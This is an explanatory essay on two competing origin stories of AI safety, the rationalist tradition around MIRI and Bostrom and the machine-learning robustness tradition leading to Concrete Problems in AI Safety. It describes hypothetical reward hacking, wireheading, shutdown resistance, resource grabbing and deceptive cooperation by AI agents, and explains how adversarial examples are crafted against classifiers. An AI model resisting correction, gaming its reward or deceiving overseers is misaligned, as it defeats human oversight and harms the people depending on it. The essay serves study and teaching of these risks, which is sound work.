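# Two founding stories of AI safety in courses and textbooks: the rationalist community and machine-learning research

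## What are the two founding stories of AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It covers problems ranging from faults in products already in use to the possibility that people lose control of machines far more capable than themselves. The field now has university courses and textbooks, and the people who write them disagree about when it began. Some date it to a small non-profit founded in 2000 and the writers around it. Others start with a paper that six machine-learning researchers published in 2016.

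Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, take the earlier date. They describe most thought about dangerous AI before the millennium as speculation, mentioning Alan Turing, I. J. Good's 1960s idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the "singularity". They date the start of formal work to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded an Oxford institute in 2005. Burden et al. end this period with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and say that experiments on real systems became common only after that.

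Simon Fraser University's computer science course notes, *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, begin differently. The writer first concedes that many examples of AI safety issues involve super-intelligent machines, such as one that kills all humans to turn their atoms into paper clips, and adds that to many people such ideas seem "more science-fiction than science". The notes then go straight to safety problems in systems that exist today, using *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). This opening gives no dates and doesn't say who founded the field, but a reader infers a history from the order of presentation, in which far-fetched talk comes first, then the paper, and then the subject proper.

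The chapter is an example of the rationalist story. The story is named after the rationalist community, the people and organisations that formed around the website LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. In this story, a few people, most of them outside computer science departments, saw around 2000 that very capable AI could be catastrophic. They founded an institute and built an audience, Bostrom's book brought the argument to the wider public, and machine-learning researchers became involved afterwards.

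The course notes fit the machine-learning story, in which AI safety grew out of technical work on making learning systems reliable and became its own field when Amodei and colleagues published a list of problems that researchers could test. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced their paper on Google's research blog, sums up most of this story when it calls earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

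### The basic terms

Both stories use a few technical terms. The Georgetown University think tank CSET defines machine learning as the subfield of AI "in which computers learn patterns and form associations based on data". Programmers don't write the rules by hand. They choose a model with many adjustable numbers, give it examples, and use a procedure that repeatedly changes the numbers to reduce the "loss", a measure of how wrong the model's answers are.

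In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. It receives a number called the reward after its actions, and training pushes it towards behaviour that is expected to collect the most reward over time. So in both cases a person has to express what they want as a quantity, and the system learns to optimise that quantity.

Problems arise when maximizing the quantity doesn't produce what the designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. It would then score perfectly in a dirty office. Meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. Wireheading, an older term, is the special case in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal.

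Robustness is a model's ability to keep working on inputs that are unusual, hostile or unlike its training data. Researchers use the term "distributional shift" when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. For example, the cleaning robot may have learned strategies in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor. In a more realistic example from the same paper, speech recognisers of the time that had trained only on small standard datasets did badly on noisy or accented speech. They were also usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions, so users got no warning.

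An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss. Alignment is harder to define. Burden et al. count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, an AI system can be perfectly aligned with its owner and still be very bad for everyone else. Other writers use the word more narrowly or more broadly, but they share the aim of making a system's goals or behaviour match what people intend.

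### The dates

Hardly anyone on either side disputes the sequence of events. Most of the dates below appear in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

- July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.
- 2009: LessWrong opens. Its seed material is a run of posts that Yudkowsky had written for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Robin Hanson started in 2006.
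- January 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on machines much smarter than the best human minds.
- January 2015: an open letter calls for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Amodei and colleagues put the number of signatures at 8,600 by the following year.
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears.

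Sources differ on whether the institute changed its name in 2012 or 2013. Burden et al. give 2012, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the change loosely after that year's Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. According to the institute's own announcement (MIRI, 2013), it agreed to drop the old name in December 2012, when Singularity University bought the Summit and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their brands. It made the new name public on 30 January 2013.

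The announcement also shows where the institute thought it was heading. Researchers had told its staff that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". Staff wrote that the new name suited a shift "toward more technical research". At the same time, the institute was handing over its conference and its teaching of rationality to other organisations. The institute central to the rationalist story was thus trying to look more like an ordinary research institute three years before the main paper in the machine-learning story appeared.

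### Three things "founding" can mean

People agree on the dates but still dispute which of them counts as the beginning. Part of the dispute is over what it means to found a field. It can mean being the first to state the field's problem, the first to organise people around that problem, or the first to turn it into a research programme that others can join. The same people need not have done all three.

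Both stories start too late if AI safety began when someone first stated the problem. Good wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Timelines Wiki goes back further, to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It quotes Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who judged in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that it was still unsolved. Amodei and colleagues cite a paper more than twenty years older than their own, which proposed that AI researchers look for ways to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans.

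A defender of the rationalist story can fairly reply that Burden et al. know about Good and Vinge and still start the formal work in 2000, because the earlier writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims. But this reply changes the test to who first argued the point rigorously, which is harder to date and easier to dispute.

The Singularity Institute's best claim to have founded AI safety is that it organised people. It existed in 2000, ran a yearly conference from 2006, and was closely associated with a large web forum from 2009. Nothing in the machine-learning story from those years matches that. But according to Timelines Wiki, the institute's stated mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted to build the machine as well as make it safe, and Yudkowsky was already writing about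 how to make it safe. Burden et al. say it is unclear exactly when the institute moved from creating advanced AI to guarding against its dangers. Someone who thinks a safety field begins when people organise mainly to reduce a danger could reasonably date its start to several years after 2000.

A research programme that others can join lets a newcomer with ordinary training pick a problem, work on it, and have strangers judge whether the work succeeded. Amodei and colleagues aimed to make this possible. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each of their five. One was to train a speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented recordings. A graduate student could start on that immediately without holding any view about superintelligence.

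Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called the paper "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives", which suggests that work on AI safety was already under way. Even machine-learning researchers do not always treat 2016 as the starting point. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda from within machine learning, listed a 2015 survey of research priorities by Russell and others as "an early work" and credited the 2016 paper with making several directions more concrete.

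*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the yearly number had grown since 2016. That timing fits the machine-learning story, but it is weak evidence that the founding document led people to join the research programme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suppose that part of the growth came from the spread of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI. That spread would have led to more safety papers even without a founding document. The review also leaves out discussions on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, so it would miss a programme already running there that others could join.

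Some writers credit both groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say that the field "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and that *Concrete Problems* (2016) then made their concerns operational. This combined story is attractive because it gives each side the kind of founding it cares most about. It depends on the 2016 paper having taken over the philosophers' problems and made them testable. If the paper drew mainly on older machine-learning research, the combined story is wrong about how the two sides are connected.

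### What to ask of each story

How people define AI safety does much to determine which work they include in its founding story and what starting date they choose. Burden et al. are writing a history of what they call AI existential safety, meaning the prevention of harms on the scale of extinction, so a speech recogniser that fails on accents falls outside it. CSET describes AI safety as "an area of machine learning research" on the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems. On that definition, it is hard to see how an institute with a plan for Friendly AI in 2000 could have begun the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to treating existential risk as the defining concern. They trace the field's roots to systems engineering and safety practice, and they worry that the narrower definition shuts out researchers who care about safety but approach it differently.

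The two stories also differ in who gets credit. In the rationalist story, it goes first to Yudkowsky and then to Bostrom. Penguin, which publishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, reflects this on its page for the book by calling Yudkowsky "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment", though publishers tend to praise their authors and the quotation refers to alignment rather than safety. In the machine-learning story, the credit goes to six people who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and to the robustness researchers before them.

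The most important practical difference between the two stories is which method newcomers should learn. Burden et al. describe the work of the 2000s as reasoning with decision theory and probability about idealised rational agents, when nobody had a dangerous system to examine. Olah wanted concerns grounded "in real machine learning research". If the field began with the work of the 2000s, its founding achievement was to think correctly about machines that did not yet exist, and newcomers should learn to do the same. In the machine-learning story, that thinking was a prelude, and newcomers should run experiments.

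## What does the story that begins with the Singularity Institute say?

This story starts with a plan to build "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the Singularity Institute's early thinking. He used the term for "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He thought such systems might go far beyond the human level very quickly, because they could improve themselves, add hardware, and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons.

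That possibility ruled out most of the obvious precautions. Yudkowsky would not accept a design that stayed safe only while the machine had limited intelligence or held a false belief, since either kind would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force, so in his view its makers had to get its goals right.

In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about this. He imagined a sceptic's story in which an AI's makers ask it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story has force only because everyone who hears it already knows the behaviour is unfriendly. He argued that people have some internal machinery for making such judgements, and that an AI that fully understood it might need no compromises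 in its design. Bostrom later used the same scenario as a warning. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for people reading his book, lists the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe" among the ways a project could go wrong.

The early plan also included policy positions. In the headings of his policy chapter, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) and a plus sign beside "selective support". Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what the machine should aim for. The machine would carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that he did not specify how much agreement this requires. The institute published both texts itself, and they don't read like journal papers. In the 2004 introduction, Yudkowsky joked that his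 account would stay current until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", and then added that it had taken two days.

### From building to warning

According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's official mission changed in 2007. Yudkowsky's writing had begun to change a little earlier. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that also covered asteroid strikes and physics disasters. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited the book, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008. But Yudkowsky hadn't dropped the original project. When he announced the draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it.

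Much of the chapter's opening describes how badly people predict minds unlike their own. Yudkowsky recalled pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had probably never asked why a giant bug would find her attractive. He also described an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said they believed that God could attend to many events at once, but when they retold stories about God, they had him do one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake, though less strongly. This is good evidence that people shouldn't predict an AI by imagining themselves in its place, but it isn't evidence about what an AI would do.

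Yudkowsky looked to engineering for that. Nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but chip designers can promise that a chip multiplies correctly because they choose designs they understand. He thought some early neural-network researchers had lacked this understanding, and he compared their hopes to alchemy. He thought catastrophe could result if researchers combined algorithms that worked without deeply understanding the whole system, yet believed it would be friendly. He wrote this several years before deep learning took over the field, and it describes fairly well what many people now worry about, although he expected little from the methods that became dominant.

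Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" in January 2006. Wiener and Good had both published on the danger decades earlier, so his statement is too strong as a historical claim.

Yudkowsky told readers to begin with his companion chapter on cognitive biases, because he thought bias does more damage when a problem is hard and information is sparse. LessWrong came out of the same concern. He believed that humanity might get only one attempt at a self-improving AI, so researchers could not learn by trial and error. They would have to reason their way to the answer in advance, which meant becoming better at reasoning. This is why a website about cognitive bias, quantum mechanics and the theory of knowledge appears in the history of a technical field. Not all of its readers accepted his picture of the danger. Robin Hanson, whose blog first carried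 Yudkowsky's posts, expected machine intelligence to grow much more gradually.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known argument in this tradition came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. Omohundro presented the idea in a ten-minute slot at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using a chess-playing robot as his example. The argument is easiest to follow in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

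He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The definition applies to any goal and any design, including neural networks and theorem provers.

Chess is a simple goal, but a robot that also plays checkers has to weigh one game against the other. Economists describe such weighing with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. To find the expected utility of an action, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

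EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action and the sum runs over all outcomes *o*. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

Omohundro expected machines to behave like this because of a theorem, going back to John von Neumann, that an agent is open to exploitation if it doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility. It can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. In markets and in evolution, competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are exploiting at the time, but a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove every such weakness, as long as this didn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems will come to resemble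 the economist's ideal agent.

The "drives" follow from this. If someone switches the chess robot off, it plays no more chess, so preventing the switch-off has higher expected utility than allowing it. Matter, energy and computing time all help it play, so it has reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now. It also has reason to improve its algorithms, because better ones would improve every future game. And it would protect its utility function, because a future version with a different one would pursue something else. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist turns into one that burns books.

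He thought that designers could avoid wireheading by defining the robot's utility as the number of chess games it actually wins, rather than the number in its internal win counter. A robot that values the counter can raise it without playing chess, but doing so gains nothing for a robot that values actual wins.

Omohundro reached these conclusions by deduction and didn't report any experiments. Nobody had built a chess robot that resisted being switched off. He allowed that careful designers might counteract the drives, which he called "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The most doubtful step is from the claim that exploitable agents lose resources to the claim that advanced machines will become ideal agents. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts most of Omohundro's conclusions but weakens this step. He says that an agent that never expects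 to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and may save effort by not correcting them. Burden et al. add that humans are generally intelligent and don't obviously maximise any utility function.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses Omohundro's paper alongside the forecasts of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. That grouping seems right, because the paper's mathematics is about ideal agents and the claim that real machines will resemble them is a forecast.

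### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom divided the argument in two. One part, his orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have great skill at these and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without acting morally, even if a sufficiently intelligent being might be expected to discover what is right and do it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts which move anyone who fully understands them, but a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The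 man may be irrational, but he can still plan well. This reply works because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, in the sense he thinks matters for predicting what a system will do.

Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone will build a dangerous machine. To argue that there is a danger, Bostrom also needs the claim that good goals are hard to install. He makes this claim more tentatively, saying that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare.

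The instrumental convergence thesis is his version of the drives. Some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals, in such a wide range of situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. I think the change of wording was needed in any case,

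 since Omohundro had compared his robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", which is the kind of human-like picture that Yudkowsky had warned against.

Bostrom allows more exceptions to his thesis than popular versions do. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent may change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. If an agent has equally powerful rivals, they may already have taken the resources, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such competition changes the reasoning. His firmest conclusions are about a single superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

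Together the theses lead to the argument's famous conclusion, that a superintelligence merely indifferent to humans would have reason to push them aside. It could have almost any final goal, and it would achieve most such goals better with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, but humans use resources and can interfere. Good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of safety, because a machine might cooperate only as long as cooperation serves its goal.

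An off switch doesn't obviously solve the problem. Burden et al. describe a result by Soares and colleagues about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent resists shutdown if it has too little utility compared with other actions, and forces its overseers to press the button if it has too much. If designers balance the two exactly, the agent has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Researchers call the missing property corrigibility, meaning that overseers can easily correct the system.

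### A million paperclips

According to Timelines Wiki, Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in a 2003 paper. The maximiser is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything, including people, into paperclips or paperclip factories. The obvious remedy is to ask for a fixed number. Bostrom's 2012 paper has a footnote about an agent whose goal is only 32 paperclips, and Burden et al. retell the problem with a million.

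Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and utility 0 otherwise. It has made enough paperclips to be 99.9% sure that at least a million exist. If it stops now, its expected utility is 0.999.

The agent could also count again. A recount helps only because the agent can make up any shortfall it finds. If a recount would catch nine out of ten shortfalls, it raises the chance that a million paperclips exist from 99.9% to 99.99%, and expected utility rises by 0.0009. Stopping adds nothing, so the agent counts. The next recount adds 0.00009 and the one after that 0.000009. The gains shrink tenfold each time and together can't exceed 0.001, but they never reach zero. If counting doesn't lower its utility, the agent never stops, and it has reason to acquire more equipment to count with.

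The result depends on recounting not reducing the agent's utility. If each recount reduced it by 0.0001, the agent would do the first and decline the second. Bostrom himself says the agent keeps testing only as long as no other action has higher expected utility. People usually have other things to do, so they rarely keep checking anything forever.

A critic can say that the example shows only what happens to an agent with one goal and no penalties, which no sensible engineer would build. A defender can answer that the engineer must then penalise the agent for everything it might use up or damage, since a penalty for using electricity wouldn't protect a forest. Telling the agent to stop once it is 99.9% sure could also fail, because an agent rewarded for its own confidence could raise that confidence without checking any paperclips, much like the robot with the win counter. The example shows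 that a small target is not enough to limit what a maximiser does, though it doesn't prove that every limited goal ends in disaster.

### *Superintelligence* and its critics

Bostrom's 2014 book collected these arguments and many others, and introduced them to readers who had never heard of LessWrong. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces the ideas to the transhumanist movement that Bostrom had joined two decades earlier, whose members expected technology to transform human life. The profile credits him with organizing ideas that might not otherwise have survived outside the internet.

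Brundage reports in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended Bostrom's book. Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping AI under control. The NZ Herald wrote that nobody could attend a technology conference any more without hearing about "the AI anxiety". Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, lists Stephen Hawking among those who applauded the book, but Brundage and Burden et al. name only Gates and Musk. Hawking was certainly worried about AI, but that doesn't mean he endorsed Bostrom's argument.

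Wilks was unimpressed and argued that science fiction had helped motivate the idea's revival. That may be true of some readers, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticised Bostrom's argument in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He objected above all to Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement. He also thought Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow without limit, and moved too easily from great intelligence to "virtual omnipotence".

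The institute, by then called MIRI, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which quotes these objections and argues that they overstate Bostrom's claims. He never said that building a generally intelligent machine would be easy or that intelligence could be infinite.

These corrections seem fair, but they don't answer Davis's main objection, which is that a machine able to learn physics and politics shouldn't find ethics so much harder. Yudkowsky's hopeful answer to the Riemann story in 2001 similarly relied on an AI coming to understand how humans judge. The best reply available to Bostrom is orthogonality, the idea that a machine might fully understand what people consider right and still have no goal that makes it act on that understanding. The dispute is then about what training makes a machine pursue rather than what the machine can learn, and a definition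 of intelligence can't settle it.

### Who gets the credit

In this story a small group gets the credit, and the group's own texts confirm the connections between its members. Yudkowsky thanks Bostrom and Hanson for comments in his 2006 draft. Bostrom, in his 2012 paper, quotes Yudkowsky's passage on the bug-eyed monster and calls Omohundro's papers "pioneering". The ideas had also reached the mainstream before *Superintelligence*. The archived encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, which summarises Yudkowsky (2008) on designing friendliness in from the start.

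Yudkowsky still tells the story but now draws a different lesson from it. In 2001 he counted giving up the technology among the bad options. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The main strength of this account is that it explains why people worried about AI before capable systems existed. Testing the best chess programs of 2008 would not have revealed an off-switch problem, because they had none. Omohundro's argument assumed only a goal and an agent good at pursuing it, so he could make it without a dangerous machine to examine. A history that starts in 2016 has trouble explaining why people had already founded institutes and written books.

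The account is much weaker on what happened afterwards. A researcher can't learn from a proof about ideal agents what to measure in a speech recogniser, and even MIRI added a machine-learning agenda in 2016. Timelines Wiki shows how easily a history can understate the later work. Its compilers call *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper", but they list it as one event of 2016 alongside new research centres and a large funder's decision to make AI safety a focus area. This is partly because they set out to record the launches of organisations and most of that funder's grants. Their summary of 2013 to 2022 covers MIRI's change of name, Bostrom's book, about ten new organisations and the public remarks of Musk, Altman and Gates, but omits *Concrete Problems* and all the research on robustness.

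## What does the story that begins with machine-learning research say?

The machine-learning story begins with the robustness research missing from Timelines Wiki's summary. Well before 2016, researchers were publishing on robots that wreck themselves while learning, classifiers that fail when their data change, and pictures that fool a classifier but not a person. Their papers appeared in ordinary machine-learning journals and conferences, with examples such as model helicopters and spam filters.

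### Learning without breaking the robot

A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know. In a video game a bad choice loses a few points, but a real machine may not survive one. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that nearly all the proofs that standard methods explore efficiently assumed the agent could get from any state to any other. This property, called ergodicity, means informally that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Most physical systems don't have it. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly back to where it started.

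Under their own definition of safety, a plan for exploring is δ-safe if a robot recalled at an unpredictable moment could return to its starting point with probability at least δ. The robot also needs a return plan it can follow. If it knows that one of two routes leads back, but not which, it may still get stuck.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. Because the new condition is stricter, the robot sometimes refuses a move that would have been safe.

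They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data for an area of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so any crater could trap it. They scored each run by how much it reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain. An ordinary explorer, which ignored safety, soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The rover scored 7,680 with a required safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 with 0.70. Even the more cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the one that ignored safety, and accepting more risk raised the score further. The test covered only one patch of simulated ground, and the advantage depends on the terrain having traps.

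Researchers had been working on related questions for decades. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) cite work on risk from as early as 1972. They found no established way of classifying the methods, so they proposed dividing them into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change only how it explores, for instance by giving it demonstrations or a teacher it can ask for help.

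An example from Matthias Heger's work in 1994 shows why someone might change what an agent maximises. One policy has an expected return of about 311 and a worst case of about 44. A second policy gets about 310 whatever happens. An agent that maximises the average return picks the first, while one that maximises the worst case picks the second. Most people would probably prefer the second policy, but worst-case reasoning can go too far. Heger's learning method was extremely pessimistic when another researcher tested it in 2003.

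García and Fernández introduce the subject with situations where "the safety of the agent" matters, such as those involving expensive robots. They also mention injury to others, but much of this literature is about protecting the machine. Omohundro, by contrast, worried about a robot that protects itself too well. Both groups used the word "safety" and some of the same mathematics, but it would be an exaggeration to say they were working on the same problem.

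### Pictures that fool a classifier

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong answer. They found changes that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, a leading image-recognition network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

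Random noise had a much weaker effect. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Much smaller changes designed for that network reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other models, including networks trained on entirely separate data. The error rate ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of digit classifiers, but it was high enough to show that the problem wasn't limited to one network.

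A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can move every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total. If there are *n* pixels and the average size of a weight is *m*, the total changes by

ε × m × n

If a digit image has 784 pixels and the average weight is 0.1, changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the weighted total by only about 0.001, but changing every pixel by that amount moves it by 0.784. Larger images have more pixels, so the same small change to each pixel has a larger effect. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way, which their designers choose because it makes them easier to train.

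The explanation also led the researchers to a quick method of attack. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's loss, and moved every pixel by the same amount, ε, in that direction. One digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When the researchers included such images in training, the error rate on them fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead barely helped. The improved network was still 81.4% confident, on average, in its wrong answers. The result covers only one kind of attack on small pictures of digits.

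### When the data change

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, collected work on distributional shift, a more ordinary failure that textbook methods assume will not happen. A spam filter that took years to develop may have to handle kinds of spam that did not exist when the work began. The editors wrote that the problem had received little attention until recently.

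Much of the research deals with a simpler case called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct output stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira published the standard remedy, importance weighting, in 2000, the year Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a classifier handles two types of case, and type B is much harder than type A.

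| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 30% |
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% |
| Share of cases in use | 20% | 80% |
| Importance weight | 0.22 | 8 |

On data with the training mix, the average error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

With the mix it meets in use, the average is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%

The classifier is the same, but it makes five times as many errors, and a developer who tested it only on the old mix would not know.

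The importance weight of each type is its share in use divided by its share in training. For type A that is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and for type B it is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. Multiplying each error by its weight recovers the right figure from the old data:

0.9 × 0.22 × 2% + 0.1 × 8 × 30% = 24.4%

The developer needs to know the new mix of cases but not the correct answers for any of them. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved that this kind of weighting gives an almost unbiased estimate when researchers repeatedly hold back part of their data for testing. They then used the estimate to choose between versions of a simple model. In a thousand simulated trials, the versions they chose had an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for versions chosen by the ordinary unweighted check and 0.069 for the best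 possible choices.

The estimate becomes unreliable when type B is rare in training. Suppose only one training case in a thousand is type B, with the same error rates and the same mix in use. The weight for type B is now 0.8 / 0.001, or 800. A test sample of 1,000 cases contains one type B case on average. About 74% of the time, the sample will contain no type B errors, and the developer's estimate will be roughly 0.4%. A single type B error raises the estimate to about 80%, and two raise it above 160%, which is impossible for an error rate. The average estimate over many samples is still 24.4%, but the developer has only one sample, and the estimate from it will be far from 24.4%.

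Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of unweighted cases that would be as informative. For 1,000 cases, it is about 155 in the original example and less than 2 when type B is that rare. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may fail when this number is small. The mathematical guarantees also require the average squared weight to be finite, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that real data often don't meet this condition. Weighting also can't make up for missing type B cases if the training data had none.

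Another weakness, which matters more for safety, is that the method assumes type B cases are no harder in use than in training. Amodei and colleagues call this kind of assumption very strong and untestable, because checking it would require the correct answers that the developer lacks. A system that relies on it could therefore fail without anyone noticing.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

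Amodei and colleagues combined these lines of research with some newer worries and called the subject accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sorted their five problems by where the design process goes wrong.

In the first group, the designer has written down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but no one can list everything a robot might break. A general penalty for changing the room would avoid the need for such a list, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but this is a poor comparison when the robot is carrying something heavy and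 doing nothing would mean stopping suddenly.

Reward hacking belongs in the same group. Besides the robot that covers up messes, Amodei and colleagues imagine one whose designer notices that a well-cleaned office uses a lot of bleach. If the designer rewards bleach use, the robot can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. They also cite a real case in which engineers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, but got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

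In the second group, the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check it often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but not about every object it finds. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a system with limited checking. As a first experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests showing an agent its reward in only 10% of its practice runs and measuring whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time.

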